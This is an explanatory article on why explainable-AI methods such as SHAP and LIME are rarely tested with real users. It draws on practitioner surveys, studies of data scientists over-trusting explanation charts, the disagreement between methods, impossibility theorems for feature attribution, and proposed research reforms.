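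Incentives could still be responsible, because a workshop paper usually helps a career less than a main-conference paper, and researchers plan their work long before workshop organizers invite it. Srinivas and his co-authors also wondered whether the useful applications were hidden in companies or other academic fields, and ran their survey of practitioners partly to find out.

### No stated user and no stated task

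An experiment needs participants and something to measure. A paper that presents a method for "increasing trust in high-stakes decisions" specifies neither, so a researcher who wanted to test the method would first have to invent a use for it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11% of the conference papers formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve, although about 20% emphasised theory. They also point out that some explanation methods have settings with no clear meaning. LIME, for example, requires a definition of the neighbourhood around an input, but users can't tell from the method which purposes a wider neighbourhood would serve better.

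This is one of the better-supported reasons, but a paper can name a user and a task without a formal definition, so the 11% understates how many do. A precise definition also doesn't guarantee a test. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for their clear objective, yet Haag's meta-analysis found few experiments to pool and no clear benefit from such explanations.

A related complaint about taxonomies is that a merchant can't use one to look up which method suits fraud review. The classification of evaluation methods has become almost as confusing as that of explanations. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a talk by Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications, often with overlapping names.

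Of the reasons critics give for why usefulness is seldom tested, the influence of taxonomies has the least support. Nobody has shown that taxonomies reduce the number of tests. They may instead reflect what researchers have measured, because classifying methods by purpose would require evidence about which methods serve which purpose.

### What 34 users of explanation methods reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people with experience of post-hoc methods about a recent project. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

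| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Ran a user study to check whether the explanations were correct | 11.8% |
| Did not check whether they were correct | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check their quality | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting them into existing work | 38.2% |
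| Found them moderately or significantly helpful | 76.5% |

The survey is small, and 11.8% is only four people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be from about 5% to 27%. It was not random, and people who had found explanations useful may have been keener to respond. About 71% of the respondents worked at universities and 18% in industry, so the results apply more to researchers than to companies. The user-study question also concerned correctness, so a respondent who had tested usefulness might not have ticked it.

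Twenty-six of the 34 respondents thought the explanations had helped, and 15 had not known how to check their quality. Someone who is already satisfied and has no standard test available has little reason to run an experiment.

The satisfied respondents may well have been right to be satisfied. Their most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust (both 58.8%), followed by debugging (52.9%). A developer who finds a mislabelled column through SHAP can confirm the error by looking at the data. Without a formal test, it is much harder to tell whether an explanation has improved a thousand fraud decisions, or whether the trust it created was deserved.

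### Engineers who trusted the charts too much

For some time, explanations have mostly served developers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed people at companies and non-profit organisations about who their explanations were for and how they used them. According to *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), the study found that engineers mainly used explanations to debug and develop models.

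Formal tests may also be lacking because, when the developer is also the user, trying the tool can seem like test enough. But two studies suggest that data scientists' impressions of a tool are a poor guide to its usefulness.

In the 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset about income, a trained model and an explanation tool. Six had a generalised additive model with its built-in charts, and five had SHAP. The researchers had planted the kinds of problems data scientists face at work and asked questions related to each one.

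| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might be out of date | 10 |
| The model's errors pointed to possible improvements | 8 |
| The average age replaced the real ages of some high earners | 4 |
| Two features contained the same information | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

The best result is partly due to the question, which asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. At most four people noticed each of the other data problems. Nobody worked without a tool, so these figures don't show whether the tools helped.

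In a study that included a survey of 197 data scientists, few participants could accurately describe what an explanation tool's charts showed, even with a tutorial. Some trusted the model simply because there were charts or because the tool was publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious. They did so even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though more experienced participants did this less.

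In the 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues made the missing comparison by asking 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model, with or without explanation tools. Those with static charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those without any tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem and took more mental effort.

Kaur and colleagues think people settled for the first answer that seemed good enough. They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. If people are asked what change would make the model predict that a 37-year-old survivor died, they might look at a chart of age and answer "make her 70". This sounds plausible, but the model would still predict survival because she was travelling first class. Without the chart, people may have had to examine the data more carefully.

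In exploratory analyses, experience did not protect people from these mistakes, while greater scepticism and lower confidence tended to go with accurate answers. These analyses can't show that scepticism caused the accuracy, but they are a reason not to rely on the 76.5% in the survey, because the most confident users were not the most accurate.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

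Even a researcher with money, participants and a clear task has to decide which explanation to test. The choice matters because different methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

One of their measures is the share of the most important features that two methods have in common:

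agreement = (features in both top-k lists) ÷ k

Suppose SHAP's top three features for the headphones payment are the shipping address, the internet connection and the new card, while LIME's are the new card, the time of day and the amount. The two lists share one feature out of three, so their agreement is 33%. The methods can also agree on a feature but rank it differently, or disagree about whether it raised or lowered the score. Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often disagreed, and that data scientists improvised rules to resolve the conflict, such as preferring the method they trusted more.

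The analysts in the 2021 fraud experiment faced similar disagreement between LIME and TreeInterpreter. Both methods may have been right, because two methods can measure different things, as LIME and SHAP did for furniture prices.

Because explanation techniques disagree, a result for SHAP may not hold for LIME, and a general conclusion requires many participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 16 feature-attribution techniques among only 24 mentions in their survey. Testing all 16 on five tasks, with 50 people in each group, would take 4,000 participants. That is about half the number Haag could pool from all the experiments that compared explanations with a prediction alone.

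This helps to explain why nobody has filled in Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix of tasks and methods, but not why inventors seldom test their own method on even one task. If anything, disagreement makes such a test more valuable, because a user who gets two conflicting explanations needs a reason to choose between them.

### What an attribution can't reveal about the model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that some of the most popular mathematical properties do not ensure that a method can answer even simple questions about the model. Researchers therefore cannot avoid testing a method just by proving that it has these properties.

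Suppose a simplified fraud model uses only the amount of a payment. Its average score is 310, and it gives the $420 headphones a score of 560. Because the amount is the only feature, SHAP attributes the whole difference, +250, to it.

An analyst wants to know whether the score would fall if the price were $400 instead of $420. The answer is yes if the model's score rises steadily with price, and no if it peaks at $400 and then declines. Both models can have the same average and the same score at $420, so that the attribution is +250 for both. Any rule that answers the question from the attribution alone will be right about one model and wrong about the other.

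The theorems make this argument general under four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction.
- **Linearity.** If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sum of theirs. This extends the argument to models with many features.
- **A rich class of models.** The user can't rule out models that behave very differently near the input. Neural networks are flexible enough to meet this condition.
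- **No other information.** The user draws the conclusion from the attributions without running the model on other inputs.

In the worst case, when all four conditions hold, the user can do no better than guess. The result covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not LIME in general, because LIME's weights need not add up to the prediction. It also wouldn't apply if the merchant had built the model so that a higher amount could never lower the score, because this would rule out the second model.

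A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about real models. It also concerns questions about the model, not whether a payment is fraudulent. An attribution that points out the payment amount may help an analyst even if it doesn't reveal what the model would predict for a $400 payment.

In practice, it helps to start from the question the analyst wants to answer. The simplest way to find the score at $400, for example, is to enter $400 and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that repeated queries like this can outperform more complicated attribution methods once someone has defined the task. The theorems therefore help explain why proofs can't replace tests more than they excuse the shortage of tests.

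### Whether methods have to come first

Some researchers would defend developing explanation methods before a theory of them. In deep learning, engineers found designs that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Explanation methods might develop in the same way. New methods can also bring quick benefits, while an agreed theory could take years. Theory built around today's methods might also be wasted if most of them turn out to be flawed.

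Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see that predictions were improving. Explainability has no such signal, so new methods may only add to the confusion.

This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower conclusion than their call to put foundations first. Deep learning progressed without much theory because it had good tests. The comparison therefore suggests that researchers can keep inventing explanation methods before they agree on a definition, as long as they measure whether the methods help. For example, Siemens learned that its workers found more defects with heat maps, and it didn't need a theory of explanation to do so.

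### Appeals, legal duties and science

A different objection is that task accuracy is the wrong measure for some explanations. Someone refused a loan may want to know why, even if the reasons would not help a bank employee make better decisions. US law requires lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for refusing credit, at least on request.

The objection is right about accuracy, but tests are still needed. If explanations are supposed to help people contest decisions, researchers could give participants a refusal based on a faulty record, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, and measure how many find the error with and without an explanation. Stumpf and colleagues similarly describe accountability as enabling users to verify that a decision rests on valid and unbiased data.

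Faithfulness matters more in explanations for loan applicants than in explanations for fraud analysts. If a lender gives a convincing reason that did not affect the decision, the applicant may spend months fixing the wrong problem. Disagreement between explanation methods is also more serious, because a lender could choose whichever method gives the least embarrassing reason.

Only 8.8% of people in the practitioner survey named compliance with regulations as a goal, though company lawyers might have answered differently.

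Explanations that serve science also need a different test. A biologist who uses an explanation to form a hypothesis can check that hypothesis in the laboratory. Research on the internals of neural networks should produce claims about models that hold up, but Srinivas says he isn't sure whether the field has produced any quantifiable claims of this kind.

### Proposed reforms

Pičulin and colleagues call for higher standards in user studies, more recognition for good ones, and less reliance on scores computed without people. Higher standards matter as much as the number of studies, because more experiments without a comparison group that sees only the model's predictions would add little to what is known about explanations.

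Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for papers:

1. Define precisely what the explanation is meant to achieve, and for whom.
2. Make claims that an experiment could refute.
3. Test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.
4. Describe a concrete use in the real world.
5. Evaluate the explanation in that setting, with people.

A paper that claims "this panel reduces losses from fraud without slowing analysts by more than five seconds" would satisfy the second item, but one that claims to "help trust" would not. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right. This addresses incentives more directly than the checklist does, since authors can agree with every item and still expect a new method to be easier to publish.

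When an experiment with people isn't possible, they would accept an automated score that researchers have already validated for the same task. At the merchant, researchers would test several explanations with analysts, find a score that predicts which ones reduce losses, and use it to screen later methods. Most of the work would then go into the first experiment. But the score might not work for a new type of explanation, and in experiments so far, no score has reliably predicted better decisions.

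Hullman is sceptical of this kind of position paper. She notes that dozens have tried to say what explainable AI is missing, often too vaguely for authors to know when they have fixed it. The checklist is more concrete, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether a use is realistic or a definition precise enough. Srinivas admits that some of the authors' own papers don't satisfy it.

### Signs of uptake

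There are early signs of change. In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to develop experiment designs that others could reuse. Stumpf and colleagues report that the group distinguished what users think they understand from what they actually understand, and recommended measuring both. Reusable designs would reduce the cost of each study and make it easier to replicate, which one speaker noted is rarely done in the field.

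Chen and Talwalkar report that a later project with Feedzai also used simulated users to screen explanations in a real application, fraud detection, and that the results agreed with the negative findings from the analysts. This is encouraging for the method, although reproducing a negative finding is an easier test than identifying an explanation that helps.

The conference papers have changed less. At ICLR 2025, the most recent of the six conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined in full, the share of these papers with user studies was no higher than at NeurIPS 2023. The share that proposed a new evaluation metric was 24%, compared with 13% to 19% at the other five conferences. One conference is not enough to show a trend, and both sets of reforms came later, so it is too early to judge their effect.
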